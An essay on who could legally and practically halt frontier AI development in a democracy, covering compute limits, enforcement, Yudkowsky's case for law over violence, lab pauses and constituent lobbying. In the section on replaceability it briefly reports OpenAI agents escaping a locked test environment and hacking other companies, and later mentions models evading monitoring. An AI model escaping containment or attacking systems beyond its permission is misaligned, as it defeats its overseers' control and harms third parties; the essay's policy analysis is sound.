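# Who Can Halt AI Development in a Democracy: Citizens, Legislators, the Military and Law Enforcement

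## What would it mean to halt AI development, and who could order it?

A halt to AI development is a binding requirement to stop building a whole class of AI systems. People usually mean frontier AI, which covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Many worry most about superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed human ability across most intellectual tasks. A moratorium is a halt meant to last until a set date or until a stated condition is met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a call, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, for a moratorium on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

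Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, put five AI laboratories at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All five are American or have American owners. No private citizen can order them to stop, so in a democracy the practical question is which public body could, and who could get it to act.

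People disagree on whether a halt is desirable. The main argument for one is that nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligent system under human control, and that losing control could mean human extinction. The main argument against is that a halt gives up the medical, scientific and economic gains of better AI, and may let a country that continues development take the lead. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would forgo useful AI and end the United States' lead, but think it is worth these losses. The size of the losses is also disputed. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a narrow ban could leave today's chatbots in use and make room for medical AI. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried about whether an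 international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

### Four things people call "stopping AI"

The mildest kind of halt is withdrawing a released model so that customers can no longer use it. Anthropic did this with two models in June 2026 after a US government order, and had restored access by July 1. A company that withdraws a model still has its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and can keep building the next one.

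A government might instead stop a single training run, in which thousands of chips work together to set those numbers from data. This can leave much of a company's work unaffected. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went on the final training runs for released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research, which an order against one run would not stop. That estimate covers one company in one year, and the share may well differ elsewhere.

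Closing one company's entire programme would also end its experiments, but its competitors' work would continue. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a rival that wanted to fill the gap could find the chips. It could also hire the closed company's researchers, who would be looking for jobs.

Halting a class of AI development requires a rule that binds every developer. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows what such a rule might contain. It sets a compute threshold, a legal limit based on the amount of computation used to train a model. New training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use when the draft appeared,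 took roughly four times as much computation to train. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because these would let developers build stronger models under the same limit.

A halt on training does nothing about models that already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats three powers separately: restricting training, restricting inference (running a finished model) and restricting post-training (further adjustment after the main training run). If a dangerous model already exists, the authorities would have to control who runs it and on what machines.

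Confusing these meanings leads people to overestimate what an order has achieved. The legal scholar Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop* that stopping AI agents already in use at one point may leave their activity running elsewhere, because many different actors control the parts. The same is true of AI development. Slowing development is a different aim from halting it, but Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government would need largely the same tools for either, since it cannot limit the pace of training that it cannot detect.

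### What frontier development needs

AI progress depends mainly on computing power, algorithms and data (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Most plans for a halt start with computing power because it is the only one of the three with a notable physical footprint.

The computing power used for AI comes from specialised chips. Barnett reports that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them, and that a small number of factories make virtually all of the best ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud providers. A government could therefore send an order to the cloud providers as well as to the AI developers.

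The chips sit in data centres that are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with an estimated capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch's researchers find data centres from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and estimate their power partly from the cooling equipment they can see. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites studied this way, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A government that can demand records and send inspectors should be able to find more. However, sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find, and their combined capacity is substantial. Any survey also goes out of date quickly, because the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

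AI computing uses tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, comparable to the consumption of New York state. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Sums that large pass through banks, investors and power companies, which all keep records.

The researchers are few by comparison. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of those who matter to frontier development. The number falls to thousands if only the technical staff of the leading companies count. However, AI systems are doing a growing share of the research, and software is much easier to copy and hide than a researcher.

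Algorithms are the hardest input to police. Scher cites an analysis of the technical innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight top-end chips to develop about half of them. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to improve on the best models must eventually test their ideas at a scale that enforcers can detect.

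All this makes training much easier to find than the later use of a trained model. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem. Even a company that had destroyed every copy could not prove it. So a government has to watch large data centres if it acts before a dangerous model exists, but may have to watch every small cluster capable of running the model if it acts afterwards.

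A satellite image of a data centre cannot show whether the site is training a model, running experiments or answering customers' questions, and one site can do all three at once. To find out, inspectors need access to the chips or reliable monitoring devices, and Barnett says the devices have not yet advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations. The advantage of targeting chips may also shrink as more owners and countries acquire them.

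### From voters to enforcement

In a democracy, the power to stop a company passes along a chain that starts with voters. They choose legislators and, in a presidential system such as the American one, the president. The legislature makes laws and grants money. The executive (the president, or the prime minister and cabinet) directs the agencies that carry out those laws. Regulators, police and prosecutors enforce them against particular people and firms, and courts decide what they mean and whether an order is valid. Soldiers enforce the law at home only in exceptional circumstances. Officials at each link hold power on behalf of those further up and can usually lose their posts for misusing it, which is supposed to keep even an inspector at a data centre answerable to voters.

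Any link may also be a veto point, a person or body whose refusal is enough to block a decision. *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) draws on a theory in political science that explains policy change by counting the players whose agreement, or at least indifference, it requires. Presidential and federal systems tend to have more veto points. In Britain the government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, so a determined cabinet has fewer people to win over than a determined American president. Because frontier development is legal today, its supporters can prevent a halt by holding one veto point, while supporters of a halt need to get past all of them. Once a halt became law, anyone trying to repeal it would face the same disadvantage.

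An order to halt AI development ultimately depends on force. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Weber (1919) defined the modern state by its successful claim to a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. Everyone else may use force only as far as the state permits, as when a guard ejects a trespasser from a data centre. A citizen who breaks in and pulls the main switch commits a crime, and the company can call the police. An officer with a valid warrant can lawfully pull the same switch, and if the company resists, more officers will come.

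States rarely have to use force to make people comply, and Weber wrote that force is neither the state's normal means nor its only one. A large company with offices, bank accounts and contracts usually obeys an order because it knows what would follow if it refused. The state's monopoly on force also constrains the officials who exercise it. Weber thought an official's honour lay in carrying out a superior's order conscientiously even when the official believed it wrong, and that without this discipline the whole apparatus would fall apart. Privately concluding that AI is too dangerous does not give a police chief or a general the right to shut a laboratory. Judges can rule a company's conduct unlawful, but they command no police force and depend on the executive to enforce the ruling against anyone who defies it.

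### Authority, capacity and will

Whether an order to halt AI development would work depends on legal authority, practical capacity and political will, which people often confuse in public debate. Legal authority is the right under existing law to order a halt. Practical capacity is the information, staff and physical means to carry it out. Post and colleagues define political will as the extent of committed support among key decision makers for a particular solution to a particular problem.

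A halt requires legal authority, the capacity to enforce it and the political will to order it, and an invented case shows how it can fail without any one of them. A company called Northmere is training a new model in a data centre outside a mid-sized town, and the technology minister wants it stopped. Her officials know the building and could cut the power within an hour. But no statute gives her the right to do so, so Northmere's lawyers obtain a court order forbidding her to interfere, and the training finishes on schedule. The following year, parliament bans training above a certain size. The ministry has only nine people to enforce the ban, none of whom can tell whether the chips in a data centre are training a model or serving customers, and Northmere trains another model. Two years later, the ministry has inspectors, chip records and the right to enter. But an election is close, Northmere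 employs 6,000 people in marginal seats, and a new minister does not sign the order to halt its training.

Post and colleagues would count some of the ministry's weakness as a lack of will, because they include capacity in their definition of political will. Otherwise, they argue, politicians can earn credit for backing measures they know will not work. That is a fair warning, but for a halt it is more useful to separate will from capacity, since a missing statute, a missing inspectorate and a reluctant minister call for different remedies. Pedley (2024), in *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a research note published by the British government, similarly complains that people in development aid blame "lack of political will" when the real obstacle may be a gap in the law, a shortage of resources or poor coordination.

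Perez finds that the US Congress has created no general power to stop AI systems, and state laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose. In forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, Perez found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The same study looked at 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where someone could have stopped the system but did not, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional power for informational, economic and societal harms, and technical means for physical harms and AI agents. Two language models did the coding, and the cases concern systems already in use, so the figures are limited as direct evidence about halting development. They do suggest that, in practice, people can lack the authority to stop a system even when they have the technical means,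 or have the authority without the means.

Governments can already track chip shipments, inspect data centres and, as a last resort, switch the chips off while inspectors watch. A more selective halt, which forbids new training but keeps existing AI services running with few inspectors in the building, would need tools that are still unfinished. This distinction reconciles the judgements of two overlapping groups at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement they propose would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, while Barnett and colleagues find that most plans for a halt rely on tools that lack even working prototypes. With weak capacity, a halt has to stop more harmless activity along with the dangerous kind. The institute advocates a halt and has produced much of the detailed technical work on how one would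 function, so people with less at stake should check its view of what is feasible.

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for an agreement like theirs did not yet exist. Post and colleagues hold that political will requires enough decision makers to get a measure approved, carried out and enforced. One convinced minister or senator would therefore not be enough. They note that a single person's willingness to act amounts to political will only if that person is a dictator.

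## Why can no individual stop AI development?

The chief executive of a leading laboratory can cancel a training run, and a researcher can refuse to work on one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks no such decision would keep the world from building superintelligence. His *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written in April 2026 after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, concludes that only a law that applies everywhere would be enough.

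### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument starts from the danger that developers could lose control of AI. They write only the fairly small program that sets a model's hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody can interpret the result. Yudkowsky expects methods of control that work on today's models to fail on a far more intelligent one. The first failure could kill everyone, leaving no chance to correct the mistake. If Iceland were the only country to allow work on such a model, a data centre there would still endanger people everywhere else.

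Yudkowsky predicts that Google would have fired and replaced Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind when Yudkowsky wrote, if Hassabis had decided that the work was too dangerous and tried to close the lab. Google's founders might be able to end AI research at the company, but the researchers would take jobs elsewhere. Individual researchers have even less influence in his account, because many people are looking for the next useful idea. If one of them stopped, someone else would find a different idea a few months later. AI researchers tell themselves this when they consider giving up their salaries, and Yudkowsky agrees that it is true, whether or not it is also an excuse.

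He argues that if a government ruined one AI company, competitors would buy the chips that the company would have bought. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, had more demand than it could meet, so it would sell as many as before. A local ban on data centres has the same weakness, because there is plenty of land elsewhere.

Yudkowsky argues that if someone stopped 5% of AI research, everyone would still die, only slightly later. The delay would also be less than 5%, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers and superintelligence is two years away, losing 5% of the researchers would delay it by about 19 days. In many other campaigns, by contrast, a small success brings a small benefit, as when blocking one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere,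 whatever happens to the others.

Yudkowsky therefore wants one rule for everybody. Governments would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. He accepts that this relies on force, including military force against a country that defied the ban after diplomacy had failed. But he thinks lawful force differs from other violence because people can learn the rules, predict the consequences of breaking them, and avoid force by obeying. He cites the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent, since it slowed their spread without a world government. One reader replied that AI offers much larger commercial rewards than nuclear weapons and is easier to develop, so more people would try to evade the rule.

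### Why he rejects violence

Yudkowsky argues that violence against the people building AI would not work, in response to critics who say that anyone who expects AI to kill everybody must favour it. Altman is as replaceable as any other executive, so an attack on him would leave the same companies with the same chips. Yudkowsky compares this to a parent whose child has cancer and who cannot cure the child by doing something terrible, however certain the diagnosis.

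He also thinks that violence harms the campaign for a law, because it frightens people and makes the public and politicians lose sympathy for the movement. Some supporters of faster AI development taunt their opponents for not turning violent, and he takes this as a sign that these supporters expect to benefit from violence.

Yudkowsky also cites statistics showing that non-violent movements reach their goals more often than violent ones, at least where the police function. The evidence is less settled than he suggests. One reader who had reviewed the research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones do not, but much less sure that violent ones backfire. Others objected that successful movements tend to hide their violence and that researchers may be reluctant to publish results that favour violence. Yudkowsky's main point does not depend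 on these studies, because an attack fails to stop the work if other people would carry it on, even when public opinion does not change.

Another reader was uneasy with an argument about effectiveness because it could suggest that violence would be acceptable if it worked. Yudkowsky had already denied this elsewhere, pointing to an earlier essay where he argues that among humans the ends do not justify the means.

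Readers disagreed more sharply about his equation of lawful force with the state. One accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but saw no reason why only states could provide it. This reader argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament upheld norms that the king was violating. A reader in Russia described laws there so broad that everyone breaks at least one, so officials can punish whomever they like and nobody can avoid punishment by trying to obey.

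These are good objections to the idea that state backing makes force predictable. Besides state backing, an AI law would need clear rules, independent courts and officials who lose their posts if they abuse it. But the objections are much weaker as arguments for private force against AI companies. When one reader asked what people should do if the law refused to act, another pointed out that they would face the US and Chinese militaries, and that winning the legislative battle would be much easier.

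### How replaceable are they?

The field has few leaders. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) describes a race between two companies whose best models had the same capability score in late November. That tie supports Yudkowsky's argument as it applies to a single company, because if either one closed, the other would already be at the same level. If both closed, the loss would be harder to replace because the rest of the industry would first have to catch up.

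His premise is weakest for chips, because no competitor could quickly replace the few factories that make the best ones. But even here no individual has the power to halt AI, because a board and shareholders could replace an executive who refused to sell chips to AI companies. The governments that have authority over the factories are in a stronger position.

Executives can delay AI development at their own companies. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company was slowing its work because of concerns about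 security and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which its leaders said came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

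So a laboratory can slow down alone, but OpenAI's pauses did not stop its competitors, and by late November its best model was level with Anthropic's. An executive who starts a pause can also end it at any time.

The value of a few weeks' or months' delay depends on how people use it. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that if Google were in the lead, closing its AI laboratory might give the world months to pass laws or make progress on alignment. The reader also thought local restrictions could add up and make it easier for other places to follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. But he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two of work on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

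The disagreement is about how fast the risk falls with time. Suppose superintelligence built two years from now has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each extra month of safety research lowers this by half a percentage point. A three-month delay would cut the risk to 18.5%, a large benefit when everyone's life is at stake. If researchers are instead decades away from being able to control such a system, three months might lower the risk only from 95% to 94.9%, and the delay would be useful mainly because it gives governments time to agree on a law.

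Yudkowsky's view is close to the second case. Anyone who finds the first more plausible has reason to reject his claim that partial efforts achieve almost nothing. His conclusion that no individual can halt AI development holds in both cases, because a three-month delay would not stop it.

### Why insiders ask for common limits

People inside the AI companies have the most direct control over development, and in 2026 many of them asked for outside help to slow it. On July 28, employees of several leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported that they asked Washington to support work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. A copy of the list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026),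 has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported that the total later passed 1,290 and included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories wanted tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a halt, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They also said that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would gain if both cooperated.

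In an invented example, two companies compete for a market worth 10 units, and each can race or slow down. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it gets 9 units and the other gets 1. Racing also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both companies. Each company's expected loss from an accident is zero if both slow down, 2 units if one races and 4 if both race.

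| Choices | Payoffs without a rule | Payoffs with a penalty of 4 for racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 |
| A races, B slows down | A 7, B −1 | A 3, B −1 |
| A slows down, B races | A −1, B 7 | A −1, B 3 |
| Both race | A 1, B 1 | A −3, B −3 |

Without a rule, company A always does better by racing. It gets 7 instead of 5 if company B slows down, and 1 instead of −1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't change these payoffs, so both companies would still have a reason to break it.

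With a penalty of 4, each company does better by slowing down whatever its competitor does, so neither races and neither incurs the penalty. But the penalty has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the expected penalty is 2, which only cancels the gain from racing. If they catch a quarter, the penalty has to be more than 8 to deter racing.

Companies that fear accidents more face a different problem. Suppose the expected harm to each is 5 if one company races and 8 if both do. A then gets 5 if it slows down with B and only 4 if it races alone, so it would race only if it expected B to race. In this situation, the companies mostly need reliable information about each other. Altman described something like this in September, when he told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman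 Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell which situation a company is in, but an enforced penalty works in both.

The example leaves out harm to the public, which a company has little commercial reason to consider. It also leaves out any third company that the rule doesn't cover, which could race and take customers from both.

### What company leaders have proposed

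In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down AI development. The first was that AI systems had started to speed up the building of their successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company and have almost the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, has since encouraged similar steps elsewhere. Such evaluators could give companies the information they lack in the second version of the example. Amodei also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.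 He says they need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He instead wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit the speed of AI self-improvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

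Anthropic's strategy is to compete at the frontier while setting a safety example that others will copy. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that the strategy draws competitors into the race to superintelligence as well as into better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are woefully inadequate. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit that keeps every company in its present position benefits the leader most, which is a good reason for someone else to write it, even if the limit itself is a good idea.

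On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and would let developers pass each limit only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. They suggest perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after the first stage of training. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76.

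The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier or government overseer. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But each company measures its loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results directly. The measure also doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

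The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, cites Kaplan's article as saying that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan also warns that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage of training would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He would therefore also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

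Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that companies could game the measure. They think a perplexity limit would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing development. In the two-company example, the laboratories have yet to agree on what counts as racing, and no inspector could penalise it until someone defined it.

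### What staff can do by refusing or resigning

Employees have the most power when they act together. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. The company could not have replaced so many people at once. But the staff were defending Altman, and they were prepared to continue the same work at Microsoft.

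A joint refusal to train a new model could be just as hard for a company to resist. Scher estimates that the leading companies employ thousands of technical staff, so the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" may be a substantial share. Signing a statement is far less risky than refusing to work, however, and nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have since debated whether to train new frontier models at all, according to an Axios investigation that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*. Many of them no longer believe that anyone can safely release their companies' most capable internal models.

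One person's resignation has much less effect, because the company can hire a replacement. If the person joins a competitor, the field loses nobody. Each resignation on grounds of conscience also leaves the company with one fewer cautious employee. Automation may further weaken the staff's position, since a strike does less harm to a company that needs fewer programmers. Anthropic disclosed in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios.

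Staff can influence how a company develops AI more easily than whether it does. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects some applicants may praise a practice mainly to get the job, but thinks the effects are usually good.

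Employees can also tell the public and lawmakers what they have seen. A week after the July statement, Democratic US Representative Josh Gottheimer cited the warnings of the people building AI, endorsed their letter and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

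## Does public pressure change what lawmakers do?

Gottheimer's call for mandatory rules was one congressman's opinion, and a law needs majorities in both chambers. Supporters of a halt disagree about how voters could produce those majorities. Some think lawmakers will act only when they fear losing their seats. Others think many lawmakers are already uneasy about AI and will act once they understand the danger and know that voters will support them.

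### Fear of losing an election

In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Kuperman (2026) is less sure than Yudkowsky that AI would kill everyone, but argues that anyone who wants a strict law has to explain how it would pass without a political movement behind it. He argues that Congress does not reliably pass even popular measures unless inaction seriously threatens its members' re-election. This is his reply to the many people worried about AI who expect politicians to change their minds on their own after a frightening demonstration, a wave of job losses or a slow change in public opinion.

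He gives three examples. Most Americans have supported legalising marijuana since 2013, but federal law still forbids it. Since 1999, more Americans have favoured ending the embargo on Cuba than opposed ending it, but the embargo, which began in 1960 and was temporarily eased under President Obama, is still in place. Asbestos causes cancer, and thousands of Americans die each year from illnesses linked to it, but Congress did not give the Environmental Protection Agency full authority over it until 2016. The agency did not ban chrysotile, one common type, until 2024.

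Kuperman picked these cases because Congress failed to act, so they can't be used to estimate how often popular measures fail. Many states legalised marijuana while Congress did nothing, which gave their residents most of what they wanted, but a state that banned training frontier models would mostly move the training elsewhere. On asbestos, Kuperman concedes that there is little polling and notes that many Americans believe a ban already exists. People do not campaign for a law they think they have, so a weak AI law or a voluntary agreement could reduce the pressure for a strong one.

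Kuperman expects AI to be harder than these issues. Even leading researchers disagree about how dangerous it is, and politicians know much less than they do. Politicians also have little reason to fear for their own jobs, since an AI system can't legally run for office. The opponents of regulation are also rich. He wrote that they had pledged billions of dollars for American elections, which was far more than AI groups on all sides spent in 2026.

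Kuperman wants to replace politicians rather than persuade them, and he promotes a presidential campaign by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. One reader objected, using made-up figures, that lobbying would be the better choice if it created a 10% chance that whichever mainstream candidate won would accept a treaty against superintelligence, while an outsider committed to the treaty had a 1% chance of winning. Kuperman answered that people can do both, and that mainstream politicians will not care about AI until a campaign shows them that voters do. On the reader's figures, the publicity from the outsider's campaign would matter more than the chance of victory if it made the mainstream winner just over one percentage point more likely to accept the treaty. The campaign could also make a treaty less likely by taking votes from the mainstream candidate who was most open to one.

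### Permission to act

Other campaigners assume that politicians don't want to die either. In their view, few people in government support building a superintelligence that nobody can control, but most have not thought about it, and those who have are afraid of looking foolish. Public concern gives campaigners an opening to explain the problem and shows lawmakers that their constituents will support them if they speak out.

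The last step in this account is common knowledge, meaning that lawmakers know their colleagues are worried too, and know that their colleagues know it. Sixty senators might each be willing to vote for a moratorium if they expected it to pass, but if each believes only ten others agree, nobody proposes it. A few public statements could change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Public disapproval is then only the last push, and less of it is needed when more lawmakers already understand the issue.

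Sceptics point out that governments have often ignored public disapproval when a technology promised profit and military power. A president or senator may see AI as the healthiest part of the economy and the best hope of staying ahead of China. They could understand the danger and still take the risk, particularly if the alternative looked like certain decline. More briefings would do little to change that decision, but Kuperman argues that a credible threat of losing the next election might.

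Supporters of the second account also argue that "stop" is an easier demand than "regulate", because voters can understand it without trusting experts to get the details right. People could support it because they fear for their jobs, dislike surveillance, or do not want machines to make humans obsolete, even if they think extinction is unlikely. This range of motives would make the movement larger but also easier to divide. A government could offer job protection to one group and privacy rules to another without restricting frontier development.

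If lawmakers respond to public pressure because they fear defeat, it should work best on those in competitive seats. If they respond mostly because they lack information or reassurance, it should also work on those in safe seats.

### What happens when constituents call

Campaigners usually contact the legislators they think they can win over, so a legislator who gets many calls and then votes as the callers asked may have planned to do so anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators receive calls, so that those who are called and those who aren't should otherwise be alike. Daniel Bergan did this in New Hampshire and Michigan, working with coalitions that were urging citizens to contact their lawmakers about major legislation, according to Michigan State University (2023), where he teaches.

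*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes the Michigan experiment that Bergan ran with Rick Cole. In 2011, a health coalition was campaigning for a state law requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm telephoned constituents of randomly chosen legislators, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm immediately connected those who agreed. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each chosen legislator and none to the others.

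Legislators chosen to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls did not produce a larger effect. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from so few constituents on most issues that a handful of calls is enough to affect their votes.

He also detected no difference between legislators in competitive districts and those in safe ones. This fits the second account better than the first, though an experiment in one state legislature could easily miss a real difference.

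The New Hampshire experiment, which Bergan published in 2009, found an even larger effect from less contact. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on whether such campaigns are worth the effort, reports that legislators received an average of three e-mails each and became 20 percentage points more likely to support the bill. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three e-mails amount to about one for every 1,000 constituents. A member of the US House of Representatives has about 760,000 constituents, so a campaign would need about 760 messages per member to match that proportion.

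Those messages would also have more competition. Members of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, and may receive twice as many now. *Writing Your Representatives* uses a rough model to try to account for this. The model assumes smaller effects than Bergan found, scales the number of messages by population, and then doubles it because Congress gets more attention. Its central estimate is that changing the outcome of one vote takes 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, with a range of 810,000 to 17 million for Congress. The estimate is an average over many votes, so a campaign that sent Congress 19,000 messages would have roughly a 1% chance of changing a result.

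Even the top of that range may be too low for a national ban on frontier AI. The model relies on two experiments, each about a single state bill, and on how often a small shift in votes would have changed past outcomes in Congress, but a ban could start dozens of votes short. Bergan notes that the Michigan bill received little media coverage and that the parties had no clear positions on it. He presumes that calls have less effect on publicised and polarising issues. Experiments on little-known state bills cannot show how lawmakers would respond to public pressure on an issue as prominent as Brexit or a presidential impeachment.

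AI was not yet as partisan as many prominent issues in 2026, so constituents may have had more influence over AI policy than over abortion or gun control. The experiments are a better guide to small decisions that few people follow, such as how much money a legislature gives to AI inspectors, where a few dozen calls might matter.

The timing of the calls also limits what campaigners can learn from them. Constituents in Michigan asked for a yes vote on a bill shortly before lawmakers were due to vote on it. ControlAI, a group that briefs British parliamentarians about AI, also helps people write to their representatives, but its standard letter expresses general concern about extinction, with no request to support a particular bill. Such a letter may reassure a worried lawmaker that voters care, but it gives an indifferent one no specific action to take.

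Congressional staff say constituents influence them. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation in which senior staff rated constituent visits above personal letters, personal letters above lobbyists, and lobbyists above form letters. Staff have an obvious reason to give that answer, since they work for elected politicians. The essay also reports that lobbyists said the opposite, though they have a reason to exaggerate their own influence.

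### Do lawmakers know what voters want?

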